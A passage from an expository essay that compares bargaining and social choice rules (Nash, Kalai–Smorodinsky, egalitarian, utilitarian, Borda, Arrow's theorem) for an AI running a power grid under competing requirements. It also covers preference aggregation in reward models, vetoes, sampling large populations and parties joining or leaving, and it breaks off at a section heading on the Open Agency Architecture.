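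The rule also requires a decision about which options define the range. Peitler and Schlag compare using only the options now available with using every possible option, and illustrate the difference with an example from David Pearce. Under one option, four children each have 1,001 toys and a fifth child dies. Under the other, the four each have 1,000 toys and the fifth child lives. If these two options define the range, the extra toy and the fifth child's life both count as 1, so the rule selects the first option by four to one. If the range also covers possible options in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy counts for almost nothing, and the rule selects the option in which the fifth child lives.

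On the grid, the wider range happens to favour the hospital. If each party's scale runs from certain failure of its requirement to certain success, both ranges are 100 points. A point then counts the same for both parties, and the sum picks P again. Whoever selects the range therefore chooses between P and Q, so it is strange to leave that choice to an engineer as a technical setting.

The parties also have to keep the range fixed if they want the timing advantage. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018) recommends the range-normalised sum because, unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, it is efficient when the parties face a lottery over future bargaining problems. This efficiency requires a common set of weights. If the parties recalculate the ranges for each summer, every point on both frontiers scores 1, and the rule allows the same wasteful splits that Nash's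 rule made. Pivato similarly argues in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* that, under certain assumptions about which problems will arise, this rule gives each person the highest expected utility of any scale-invariant rule.

*Variance normalisation* instead rescales every party's utility to have the same variance across the options. If the three policies and no AI are treated as equally likely, the hospital's gains have a standard deviation of 4.24 points and the river authority's 2.19. A river point then counts for 1.94 hospital points, and Q wins. The philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defended this method as a way to give everyone equal voting power, meaning an equal chance of changing which option wins.

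Treutlein argues against choosing a compromise by normalising utilities. In his example, two parties each have two actions. Without a deal both get 0, and the other three outcomes give them (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). Both parties' utilities have the same variance, so normalising leaves their relative weight unchanged, and the sum is largest at (−1, 3). That outcome is worse for the first party than no deal, so it would rationally refuse to take part. Treutlein suspects that every method that starts from normalised utilities has this problem. He prefers to pick a point on the frontier directly with a bargaining solution.

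The verifier can rule out (−1, 3) by discarding every policy and lottery that leaves a party below its disagreement point, as Peitler's definition does from the start. However, this constraint still allows P, where the river authority gains nothing and has no reason to sign.

### Sums hidden in preference training

Developers of language models already combine many people's preferences, usually without stating the rule they use. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to give each response a single score that predicts those choices. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what this procedure does when annotators disagree.

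The most common reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that one response beats another depends on the difference between their scores. Suppose the developers know the true share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair, and the model can give each response any score. The best-fitting scores then rank the responses by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative, which is the *Borda rule*, an 18th-century voting method. This is because, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

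The Borda rule is a kind of normalised sum. For each annotator, it gives a response a score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of alternatives the annotator ranks below it, and then averages these scores across annotators. The scores depend only on rankings, so they don't show whether an annotator prefers one response to another because it saves a child's life or because it provides one extra toy.

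Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer response X to response Y, so X wins. Now add a paraphrase of Y that everyone ranks just below Y. X still beats each alternative 55% of the time, but Y beats X 45% of the time and its paraphrase every time, so Y wins with an average of 72.5%. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-copies especially relevant to language models, which readily produce many versions of the same answer. The number of versions in the sample can then affect what the model learns to prefer. Many developers also reduce each comparison to a majority verdict before training. This gives the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many head-to-head contests a response wins, and makes X the winner again.

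The Borda rule tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over divisive ones, which critics say makes the results bland. But it does not use a disagreement point, so it guarantees no minimum to annotators in the minority.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to aggregating preferences at all. It argues that a total of stated preferences may not track people's welfare or what they could accept as legitimate, that maximising the total is computationally intractable, and that people have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Annotators may also answer a narrow question, such as whether a response is polite, and developers then treat the answer as an overall preference. The paper instead favours many AI systems, each following standards suited to its role that the people concerned have negotiated and agreed on.

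This criticism applies more to pooled ratings than to certified requirements, because the hospital and the river authority write their own specifications and know what they are asking for. The point about misreporting applies to both. Negotiated standards still need a bargaining rule, because the people negotiating them will want different standards for the same system.

### The four rules on the grid

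Banning lotteries doesn't affect the utilitarian rule, since a lottery's total never exceeds that of its best policy. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules need adapting, because none of the three policies gives the parties equal fractions or equal gains. The natural adaptation is to pick the policy that maximizes the smaller fraction or the smaller gain, respectively. Both adapted rules choose Q, as Nash's rule does, because P and R each leave one party with nothing.

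| Rule | What it maximises | What the AI runs, with lotteries | Gains of A and B | Resulting probabilities for A and B | Choice among P, Q and R alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Product of gains | Q | (6, 3.5) | 0.910 and 0.935 | Q |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fraction of each party's largest gain | Q with probability 10/11, otherwise P | (6.36, 3.18) | 0.914 and 0.932 | Q |
| Egalitarian | Equal gain, in percentage points | Q with probability 2/3, otherwise R | (4, 4) | 0.890 and 0.940 | Q |
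| Utilitarian | Sum of gains, in percentage points | P | (10, 0) | 0.950 and 0.900 | P |

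## Comparing utilities between parties, and Arrow's theorem

Suppose the river authority starts reporting its gains in units of half a percentage point. All its numbers double, so Q now gives it 7 and R gives it 10. The policies' effects on the river are the same, and the authority ranks every policy and lottery as before. If a rule now makes a different choice, it must have been comparing the river authority's numbers with the hospital's.

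The utilitarian choice does change, from P to Q, because the gains now add up to 10 at P, 13 at Q and 10 at R. The egalitarian rule selects the point where the parties' gains are equal, which is now 6.36 each. In the original units, the egalitarian choice moves from (4, 4) to (6.36, 3.18), so the river authority loses 0.82 percentage points just by writing its gains in different units.

The other two rules give the same results as before. Doubling one party's gains doubles every product, so Q still has the largest product and remains the Nash solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides each party's gain by the largest gain that party could have. For the river authority, both numbers have doubled, so their ratio is unchanged.

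### Units and levels

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes several comparisons between people that a rule might use. A *unit comparison* compares the size of one party's gain or loss with another's. The claim that moving from Q to P helps the hospital more than it hurts the river authority is a unit comparison. A *level comparison* is about which party is better off, whatever each has gained or lost.

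Sums need only unit comparisons, because shifting one party's zero changes no choice. Levels matter for *maximin*, the rule that makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls. (Rawls himself applied it to basic goods such as income and liberties, not to utility.)

Maximin compares the parties' utility levels, while the egalitarian solution equalises their gains. If the grid's raw probabilities count as levels, the hospital is worse off at Q, where it has 0.91 and the river authority has 0.935. Maximin therefore moves towards P until both probabilities are about 0.923, a gain of 7.33 points for the hospital and 2.33 for the river authority. The egalitarian rule gives the hospital only 4 points because it doesn't account for the hospital's lower starting point. If we add 5 points to all of the hospital's utilities, both parties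 start level and maximin also gives (4, 4).

| Rule | Comparison between parties | Other outcomes it uses when ranking two policies | Gains chosen before and after doubling B's unit, in the original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Units | None | (10, 0), then (6, 3.5) |
| Egalitarian | Units | Disagreement point | (4, 4), then (6.36, 3.18) |
| Maximin | Levels | None | (7.33, 2.33), then (10, 0) |
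| Nash | None | Disagreement point | (6, 3.5) both times |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | None | Disagreement point and each party's best outcome | (6.36, 3.18) both times |
| Range-normalised sum | None | Disagreement point and each party's best outcome | (6, 3.5) both times |

Every rule in the table that compares nothing between the parties uses some other outcome as a reference. Arrow's theorem explains why.

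### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow was still a graduate student when he proved the theorem, which he published in 1951. He considered procedures that take each person's ranking of some options and return one ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works for any combination of individual rankings.
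- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always follows.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With more than two options, no procedure meets all five.

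Majority voting shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose three parties rank three policies X, Y and Z. The first party's order is XYZ, the second's is YZX and the third's is ZXY. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The votes form a cycle, so the group has no best policy.

Majority voting does work if the parties' preferences are similar enough in structure. If there is an odd number of parties and none of them ranks Q below both P and R, majority voting cannot cycle among the three policies. The economist Duncan Black proved a general version of this in 1948. But Arrow wanted a procedure that people could adopt before they knew anyone's preferences. Designers who build a rule into an AI system are in the same position if the parties will write their specifications later.

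### Why cardinal utilities don't help by themselves

Arrow used only rankings, and he doubted that it made sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. The parties on the grid have cardinal utilities, which also measure strength of preference, so the theorem may seem not to apply to them.

Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) replaces each person's ranking with a utility function and specifies which changes to the numbers preserve their information. If each person may choose their own zero and unit, a rule must give the same collective ranking whatever they choose. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds in this case. A rule can escape it only by making some comparison of utilities between people or by giving up one of Arrow's conditions.

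Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a short argument for why cardinal utilities add nothing here. Independence now means that the ranking of two policies may depend only on the utilities the parties get from those two. Suppose a party's utilities for them are $u$ and $v$, with $u < v$, and take any other two numbers $u' < v'$. Changing the party's unit and zero with

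$$a = \frac{v' - u'}{v - u}, \qquad b = u' - a\,u$$

turns $u$ into $u'$ and $v$ into $v'$. So two utilities from the same party contain no information except which is larger. Strength of preference shows up only with a third policy. It is meaningful that Q takes the hospital 60% of the way from R to P, but independence forbids using that fact to rank P against R.

With two parties, a few more steps prove that one of them is a dictator. These steps assume that the rule depends only on utilities, not on which policies produce them. Blackorby and Bossert list this property as a consequence of independence, an unrestricted domain and the condition that policies which are equally good for every party are equally good for the group.

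Suppose a rule ranks P above R, siding with the hospital. We can rescale any other conflict between the two parties into this one, so the rule must side with the hospital every time, which makes the hospital a dictator. If the rule ranks R above P, the same argument makes the river authority the dictator.

The remaining possibility is that P and R tie. Then the rule ties any two options that the parties rank in opposite orders. The hospital prefers P to Q and the river authority prefers Q to P, so P and Q tie. An even coin toss between P and R gives gains of (5, 2.5). The hospital prefers P to this toss and the river authority prefers the toss to P, so P and the toss also tie. Q must therefore tie with the toss. But both parties prefer Q to the toss, so the rule violates the weak Pareto condition.

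### Escaping by comparing

The utilitarian rule avoids the impossibility because a common unit rules out most of these rescalings. The hospital can no longer shrink its numbers while the river authority's stay the same. Comparing utility levels between parties also avoids the impossibility, and it makes maximin possible.

Blackorby and Bossert also present a theorem about rules that may compare both units and levels of utility between parties. Suppose there are at least three parties, and the rule treats them all alike, respects Pareto-optimality, is unaffected by parties who get the same utility either way, and does not always favour the better-off of two parties. Then the rule must either follow the sum of utilities, except perhaps in ties, or be the lexicographic version of maximin. Roberts (2006) sees this kind of result as a limit on the whole approach, because even rules that can use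 both comparisons must leave out a range of questions about distribution.

The parties may not need an exact exchange rate. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) studies the cases between fully comparable utilities and utilities that can't be compared at all. On the grid, if one official thinks a river point should count for 1.5 hospital points and another thinks 3, Q has the highest weighted sum either way, so they can deploy Q without resolving their disagreement. They would have to resolve it if their estimates were 0.5 and 3.

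### Escaping with a reference point

Nash's rule needs no exchange rate because it violates Arrow's independence condition. Measured from the world without the AI, Q has a larger product of gains than a lottery with an even chance of P or Q, 21 against 14. Suppose the hospital's probability without the AI were 0.90 instead of 0.85. Its gains would fall to 1 at Q and 3 under the lottery, so the products would be 3.5 and 5.25. The lottery would then rank above Q, although both options give the same probabilities as before and each party still prefers the same one.

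The economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura turned this into a theory of social choice in *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979). They assume an "origin", a state that everyone considers one of the worst, and rank outcomes by the product of people's gains over it. Their version of independence lets the ranking of two outcomes depend on people's preferences over those two, the origin and lotteries among them, but not on any other outcome. *The ordinal Nash social welfare function* keeps the common worst state but also allows for people whose attitudes to risk violate expected utility theory, such as those who would pay extra to raise a probability from 0.99 to 1.

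These solutions need a reference point from which to measure gains. *Reference functions and possibility theorems for cardinal social choice problems* (Conley, McLean and Wilkie, 1996) applies the axioms of Nash, of Kalai and Smorodinsky, and of Kalai's egalitarian rule to problems without a disagreement point, where each set led to an impossibility. The paper then adds a function that selects a reference point in each problem, and applies the axioms about rescaling and comparison only to problems with the same point. This recovers close relatives of all three solutions.

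Despite the name "irrelevant alternatives", the third outcome here, the world without the AI, is relevant in the ordinary sense because it is what the parties get if they refuse to agree. Letting it affect the choice means that the parties have to agree on the facts about that world. Each has a reason to overstate its own prospects there, since a higher baseline can move the choice in its favour, as it did for the hospital in the example above.

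Giving up independence doesn't single out Nash's rule. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) conclude that anyone who aggregates rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, small ruling groups and individual vetoes. They give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods each pick a different winner.

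One of the three is the Borda rule, under which any option on the list can affect the ranking of two others, as the added paraphrase did in the preference-training example. Under Nash's rule, only the disagreement point can do this. Sprumont (2018) characterises a class of Nash-type welfare functions for decisions under uncertainty partly by a similar property, which is that adding an outcome everyone finds at least as good as the worst one they already faced doesn't change the ranking. He recommends these functions where people's best relevant outcome is hard to identify. Certified AI fits this description fairly well, because engineers can study the grid as it runs today but don't know what next year's verifier will be able to certify.

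### Choosing without one ranking

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule departs further from Arrow's framework. Removing every option that gives the hospital more than 8 points moves the rule's choice from (6.36, 3.18) to (5.71, 3.57), although both points are available in both cases. No single ranking can produce both choices, because it would have to put each point above the other. Within any one feasible set, the rule can rank outcomes by computing each party's gain as a fraction of its largest possible gain and comparing the smaller of the two fractions, but the ranking changes when either party's largest possible gain changes.

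*Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (2025) studies similar rules for dividing goods, which measure each person's result against what that person could have as a dictator. It requires consistent choices across feasible sets only when everyone's dictatorial maximum is equal both before and after the feasible set changes.

The lack of a single ranking is harmless for a one-off decision, because the engineers need only a policy to deploy, not a complete ranking. It is more of a problem for an AI that replans as options appear and disappear, because the AI could switch policies after losing an option it was never going to use.

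This failure concerns Nash's independence axiom, not the condition of the same name in Arrow's theorem. Arrow's condition requires that, with the list of policies fixed, the ranking of two policies stays the same when the parties change their views of a third. Under Nash's axiom, the parties' preferences are fixed, and withdrawing a policy that was not chosen must not change the choice. The utilitarian rule with a fixed common unit satisfies both. Nash's rule satisfies his axiom but violates Arrow's condition, because its ranking of other policies depends on what the parties think of the world without the AI. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates both.

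Arrow may have contributed to the confusion. He motivated his condition with an election in which a candidate dies after the vote, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. In that example an option disappears, as in Nash's axiom, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody's preferences change.

### A fatal release and a late delivery

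Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule are scale invariant, meaning that their results don't depend on the units used for each party's utility. This is a drawback when the parties have very different things at stake. Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant. The neighbours require that no fatal release happen this year, and the AI can raise the probability of this from 0.999 to 0.9999. A customer requires that its yearly shipment arrive on time, and the AI can raise that probability from 0.2 to 0.9. The two requirements conflict because careful handling takes time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that giving up a tenth of one improvement always allows a tenth of the other.

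| Rule | Probability of no fatal release | Yearly risk of a fatal release | Probability of punctual delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw probabilities | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.99945 | about 1 in 1,800 | 0.55 |
| Egalitarian, in percentage points | about 0.9999 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 0.201 |

The customer's range is 70 percentage points and the neighbours' is 0.09, so the raw sum gives the neighbours nothing. The egalitarian rule gives the customer almost nothing, because the customer can't gain more than the neighbours, who can gain at most 0.09 points. Both rules treat a percentage point of one requirement as equal to a percentage point of the other, which is absurd here. The two scale-invariant rules instead treat the customer's full range as equal to the neighbours' full range, and choose the halfway point.

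Halfway is better for the neighbours than the raw sum, but it is hard to defend as a decision about safety. A weighted sum would select full safety if a fatal release counted as more than about 778 times as bad as a late shipment, and most people would put the ratio far higher. The scale-invariant rules can't use that judgement, so they give the same result whether a release would kill two people or two thousand. They would also give the same result if the neighbours' requirement were about the colour of the plant's fence, provided the same fractions of each range were feasible.

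One serious argument for leaving stakes out, though, is that parties can exaggerate them. If the grid's rule were a weighted sum and the river authority persuaded the designers that each of its points was worth five of the hospital's, the rule would pick R and the hospital would gain nothing. Under Nash's rule, the same claim would not change the outcome.

Comparing utilities between people is also controversial, even when everyone is honest. One could assign the same utility to every party's best outcome, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this is fair when one person is content with cheap food and another only with caviar. Measuring people's resources or ability to function instead may be less objectionable. For the plant, that could mean counting expected deaths and days of delay, but somebody would still have to decide how many days of delay count as much as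 one expected death.

Another argument is based on consent. A customer who can veto the AI has no reason to accept a policy that leaves their shipment at 0.2, however much the neighbours would gain, so a rule that predicts or supports a voluntary agreement has to give the customer something. This argument is only as strong as the customer's claim to a veto, and it is not obvious why someone waiting for a shipment should be able to demand something in return for other people's safety.

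The customer may care about the neighbours too. Scale invariance discards comparisons between parties but keeps those each party makes for itself. Suppose the customer's utility is the probability of punctual delivery plus 1,000 times the probability of no fatal release. Full safety is then worth 0.9 to the customer and full punctuality 0.7, so both parties prefer full safety, and every rule that respects Pareto-optimality chooses it. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning preferences for AI, calls preferences about what happens to others "nosy" and counts safety concerns among them. The designers should therefore ask every party to weigh all the requirements, not only the one it wrote. An invariant rule makes the neighbours give something up in return for their safety only if the customer is indifferent to it or claims to be.

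Parties might well make that claim if it improved their bargaining position, so the designers need another way to account for the stakes, such as the weighted Nash solution. With a weight of 0.9 for the neighbours, this solution gives them nine tenths of their range, which leaves a yearly risk of about 1 in 5,300. The weight needs no common unit, but anyone who sets it on the grounds that a death matters more than a delay is still comparing utilities between the parties.

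They could instead impose a threshold before the bargaining starts, such as a probability of at least 0.9998 that no fatal release happens. Nash's rule would then pick exactly 0.9998, with punctual delivery at about 0.28. Setting the threshold also requires a judgement about what matters more, but the parties only have to agree that no shipment justifies a risk above 1 in 5,000. They don't need to agree on an exchange rate for every trade. A threshold stays the same when more parties join, whereas weights have to add up to 1, so each new party's weight reduces someone else's.

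## From a few parties to millions

Suppose a regional grid serves nine hospital operators, who all share party A's requirement and bargain with the one river authority. The policies have the same effects as before, so each operator gains 10 points under P, 6 under Q and nothing under R. The product of the ten gains is $g_A^9 \times g_B$. Between Q and P this is proportional to $g_A^9(10 - g_A)$, which peaks at $g_A = 9$, so the Nash solution moves from (6, 3.5) to (9, 0.875) and the river authority loses three quarters of its gain.

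Kalai (1977) proved in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* that copying parties in this way produces exactly the weighted Nash solutions. Giving the hospital a weight of 0.9 is equivalent to having nine copies of it among ten parties.

### Who counts as one party

Each entry below gives the gain of each A-type party and then of each B-type party.

| Parties | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
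|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A, one B | (6, 3.5) | (6.36, 3.18) | (4, 4) | (10, 0) |
| Nine A, one B | (9, 0.875) | (6.36, 3.18) | (4, 4) | (10, 0) |
| One A, nine B | (2, 4.5) | (6.36, 3.18) | (4, 4) | (0, 5) |

Adding copies of existing parties doesn't change the Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian outcome, because identical parties always have identical gains. Equalizing ten fractions or ten gains is then the same condition as equalizing two.

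Nash's rule is less harsh on minorities than the utilitarian sum. If a share $w$ of the parties want the same thing, their $1/n$ guarantees add up, and each of them gets at least $w$ times its largest gain. The nine hospitals are therefore guaranteed at least 9 points each, and the river authority at least half a point.

If the nine hospitals treat different patients, it is hard to defend a rule that gives the same answer for nine hospitals as for one. But if a single operator has registered nine subsidiaries, Nash's rule counts the same patients nine times. The river authority could also split itself into departments. Two departments would gain it nothing, because Q would remain the solution, but three would move the outcome to (5, 3.75) and nine to (2, 4.5).

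Merging has the opposite effect. If three people divide a sum under Nash's rule, each gets a third, but if two of them bargain as one, the pair gets half, or a quarter each. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, show that forming a coalition is unprofitable whenever any deal needs everyone's agreement. If nine hospitals joined a single association, their gains would fall from 9 points to 6.

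The designers could also choose a weighting between one voice per group and one voice per member. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of rules in which a group with $c$ members has bargaining power proportional to $c^\alpha$, for some constant $\alpha \ge 0$. All groups have equal power when $\alpha = 0$, and their power is proportional to headcount when $\alpha = 1$. If we use these bargaining powers as Nash weights, $\alpha = 1/2$ gives the nine hospitals together three times the weight of the river authority, and the outcome is (7.5, 2.19).

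Real groups may not have power in proportion to their size. Sethi and Yoo, in *Group bargaining*, model two groups that divide a fixed surplus, each of which must ratify the deal by its own supermajority. A group's total share doesn't depend on its size, but it rises with the majority the group requires. A hospital association would therefore have a reason to require near-unanimous approval from its members.

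For a public system, headcount seems right to me only in the sense that people should count, and not organisations.

Designers can weight each institution by the number of people its requirement protects, a number the institution can't raise by splitting itself up. They should also fix the list of parties before anyone submits a requirement, because once requirements are submitted, everyone can work out which extra parties would help them.

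### One veto among billions

Any party to a bargaining problem can veto an agreement, as Kıbrıs points out, and the standard model assumes that some agreement would leave everyone better off. Suppose a resident requires that no AI ever control the grid. This requirement is certain to hold without the AI and fails under P, Q and R. Any lottery with some chance of deploying the AI therefore makes the resident worse off, so the only outcome that harms nobody is the world without it. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all return that outcome.

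If a share $e$ of people accept no available policy, and officials draw $n$ people at random, the chance that at least one of the $n$ is such a person is

$$1 - (1 - e)^n .$$

Let $e$ be one in a million. For a panel of 1,000 people, the chance that at least one accepts nothing is about 0.1%. That chance passes one half at about 693,000 people. Among 8 billion people, we would expect about 8,000 to accept nothing, and the chance that nobody does is about $\exp(-8000)$, which is effectively zero. One in a million is probably optimistic, because some people will fill in the form wrongly.

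The panel avoids the veto only by leaving these people out. A rule for the whole population has to deal with them openly. A dispute over "fanatics" in the debate on the Open Agency Architecture concerns the same problem.

One remedy is to exclude anyone who accepts no available policy and let the rest bargain. This gives up unanimity and makes a party's inclusion depend on which policies the verifier can certify. If it could certify only P, the river authority would have nothing to gain, and the engineers might exclude it along with the resident. The remedy also gives no weight to a party that could gain nothing, but full weight under Nash's rule to one that could gain at most a thousandth of a point.

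Another remedy is a floor, which counts every gain below some small figure as that figure. With a floor of 0.1 points, the resident's gain counts as 0.1 under every policy, so it no longer affects the choice. But a loss of 1 point then counts the same as a loss of 50. The floor can also remove protection from ordinary minorities. With nine hospitals and one river authority, a floor of 0.1 leaves the outcome at (9, 0.875). With 99 hospitals, Nash's rule would give the river authority 0.0875 points without a floor but nothing with one, because the rule picks P once a gain of nothing counts as 0.1.

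A softened product adds a constant $c$ to every gain before multiplying. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) shows that as $c$ grows, the product comes to rank outcomes by the utilitarian average. With equal numbers of hospitals and river authorities, the grid's solution stays at Q until $c$ reaches 14 points, then moves towards P, reaching it at 70. The resident loses 100 points under any policy, so $c$ would have to exceed 100 to keep the product positive, and by then the river authorities gain nothing. Adding the same constant to every gain also requires a common unit, so the rule is no longer scale invariant.

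Exclusion combined with a threshold on harm is probably the easiest of these to defend, because people can see who is outside the bargain and which limits still protect them. The same decision is harder to see in the value of a floor or a constant. Another option is to give groups vetoes in proportion to their size.

### Asking a sample

Nobody can collect formal requirements from 8 billion people, so a rule has to work from a sample. Nash's rule looks well suited, because dividing its sum of logarithms by the number of people gives an average, which a sample can estimate. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) define Nash welfare as this average for AI alignment, and note that it makes sense only if every utility is strictly positive.

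If all gains are known to lie between 0.1 and 10 points, a random sample of 10,000 people is enough, whatever the size of the population, to estimate the average logarithm of the gains from a given policy to within about 0.06 with 95% confidence. This gives the geometric mean of the gains to within about 6%.

Without a lower bound on the gains, the estimate can be completely wrong. Suppose a policy gives 5 points to everyone except one person in 10,000, who gains nothing. The true product is zero, but a random sample of 1,000 people has a 90% chance of missing everyone who gains nothing, and the estimate would then be the same as if everyone had gained 5 points.

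If the unlucky person gains a millionth of a point instead of zero, and the other 9,999 people gain 5.008 points each, Nash's rule prefers this policy to one that gives all 10,000 people 5 points. In a large population, the rule therefore lets one person veto a policy that gives them exactly zero, but barely protects someone who gains slightly more. This is a serious weakness, because the rule's appeal with two parties was that it left neither with nothing.

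Cousins finds the same instability when the parties are a few groups and the sample is used to estimate each group's average utility. In one example, members of the first group always have utility 1, and members of the second have utility 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The geometric mean of the two averages is $\sqrt{p}$. Distinguishing a geometric mean of 0 from one of 0.02 requires detecting a $p$ of 0.0004, which takes about 7,500 observations at 95% confidence. If the second group has a weight of one tenth, the geometric mean is $p^{0.1}$ and the same task requires detecting a $p$ of about $10^{-17}$, and no sample size is enough for every possible weight.

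Cousins proposes averaging harms instead of benefits, giving extra weight to large harms. Estimates of these averages are much more stable. On the grid, one such rule minimises the root mean square of the two failure probabilities. It picks a lottery between Q and P with gains of about 7.9 and 1.9 points. But the rule doesn't use the disagreement point, and it treats a percentage point of outage risk as equal to a percentage point of river risk, so the parties would have to accept that comparison.

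The egalitarian rule depends on the smallest gain, which can't be reliably estimated from a sample. A random sample of 1,000 from 8 billion people has a one in 8 million chance of including the person who gains least. If everyone in the sample gains at least 2 points, we can be 95% confident only that no more than about 0.3% of the population, or 24 million people, gains less. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the same problem because it depends on the smallest fraction of their maximum possible gain that anyone receives. Designers who want to use either rule at this scale could target a percentile, such as the gain that 99% of people reach, or apply the rule to a fixed list of groups. Both options can miss a small group that nobody listed.

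The number of questions each person answers also matters. Ge and colleagues assume that people's utilities are linear in a numerical description of each option, and that researchers can choose which options to compare. One comparison per person is then enough to find the option with the highest average utility, but not to measure how unequally utilities are spread. For example, a population split into two camps with opposite preferences and a population with preferences spread evenly in all directions both divide about half and half on every question. Asking each person two questions shows whether their answers are correlated, and Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution. One comparison per person is also enough if it records whether the preference is strong.

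Alignment datasets often contain one comparison from each anonymous annotator. Under this model, such data can support a utilitarian choice but not one that accounts for inequality. The model also scales every person's preferences to the same length, which is a way of comparing people.

### When parties join or leave

A grid's customers change from year to year, so it matters how each rule's result changes when parties join or leave. Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, studies the stability axiom, which later authors call *consistency*. It requires that when some parties leave with their shares, the rest have no reason to renegotiate.

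Lensberg proves that Nash's rule is the only one that is consistent, Pareto-optimal, scale invariant and unaffected by the parties' names. The proof does not use Nash's disputed independence axiom, and instead of full Pareto-optimality it needs only that a party with nobody to bargain with takes its best option. The original argument allows an unlimited number of potential parties, but Thomson (2020), in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*, reaches the same conclusion with a bounded population and a weaker continuity condition than earlier work used.

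With two hospitals and one river authority on the grid, Nash's rule gives each hospital 6.67 points and the river authority 2.92. If one hospital settles and leaves, the other two parties' points stay the same. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the same departure raises the remaining hospital's points from 6.36 to 7.33 and lowers the river authority's from 3.18 to 2.33.

A second axiom, *population monotonicity*, favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989), a chapter by Thomson and Lensberg, considers a newcomer with equally legitimate claims who joins a group whose opportunities stay the same. The axiom requires that no original party gain from the arrival, because everyone should share any sacrifices needed to make room for the newcomer.

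Nash's rule fails this test when the second hospital arrives. The first hospital's gain rises from 6 to 6.67 points, while the river authority gives up some of its own gain for both hospitals. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian outcomes do not change. *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* proves that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only scale-invariant rule that passes the test and meets standard conditions of optimality, continuity and equal treatment. With three or more parties, the optimality condition must be the weak one, as the railway example showed.

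So a designer who wants scale invariance has to decide whether to worry more about parties joining or parties leaving. Population monotonicity removes a party's incentive to bring in allies. Consistency lets parties who have settled leave without changing the outcome for the rest. A fixed list of parties already largely prevents anyone from bringing in allies, so consistency is the more useful property for a system with many local agreements.

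Lensberg has a more general result about systems in which separate public bodies each seek a fair outcome for their own clients. Their decisions can fit a single standard of fairness for the whole society only if the rule they follow is consistent. A rule that is consistent, continuous and Pareto-optimal must maximise a sum in which each term depends on only one party's utility. Nash's rule does this, since it maximises a sum of logarithms.

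The lexicographic version of the egalitarian rule is consistent but not continuous. If three parties can gain up to 1, 2 and 3 points without affecting one another, the rule gives each party its maximum. But if the true frontier is slightly curved, so that taking a point from one party helps another by a tiny amount, the rule can drop all three to about 1. Lensberg remarks that this might make a user worry about data quality, and certified bounds are seldom exact.

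Even with a consistent rule, local bargaining may not find the right outcome. With two hospitals on the grid, every lottery between Q and P, except P itself, passes Nash's test for each pair of parties when the third is held fixed, but only (6.67, 2.92) is the Nash solution for all three. Local teams could stop at (9, 0.875), where no pair would have a reason to reopen the talks, so someone still has to check the outcome against the whole list of parties.

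Adding parties also weakens a link between Nash's rule and the egalitarian and utilitarian rules. With two parties, if new options lower either the smaller gain or the total under Nash's rule, they always raise the other. For example, when policy W became available to one hospital and one river authority, the smaller gain fell from 3.5 points to 3, but the total rose from 9.5 to 13. *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* proves that with three or more parties, no rule that maximises a symmetric, strictly concave welfare function guarantees this. Better verification tools could then leave the worst-off party with less and also lower the total.

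## Nash bargaining in the Open Agency Architecture

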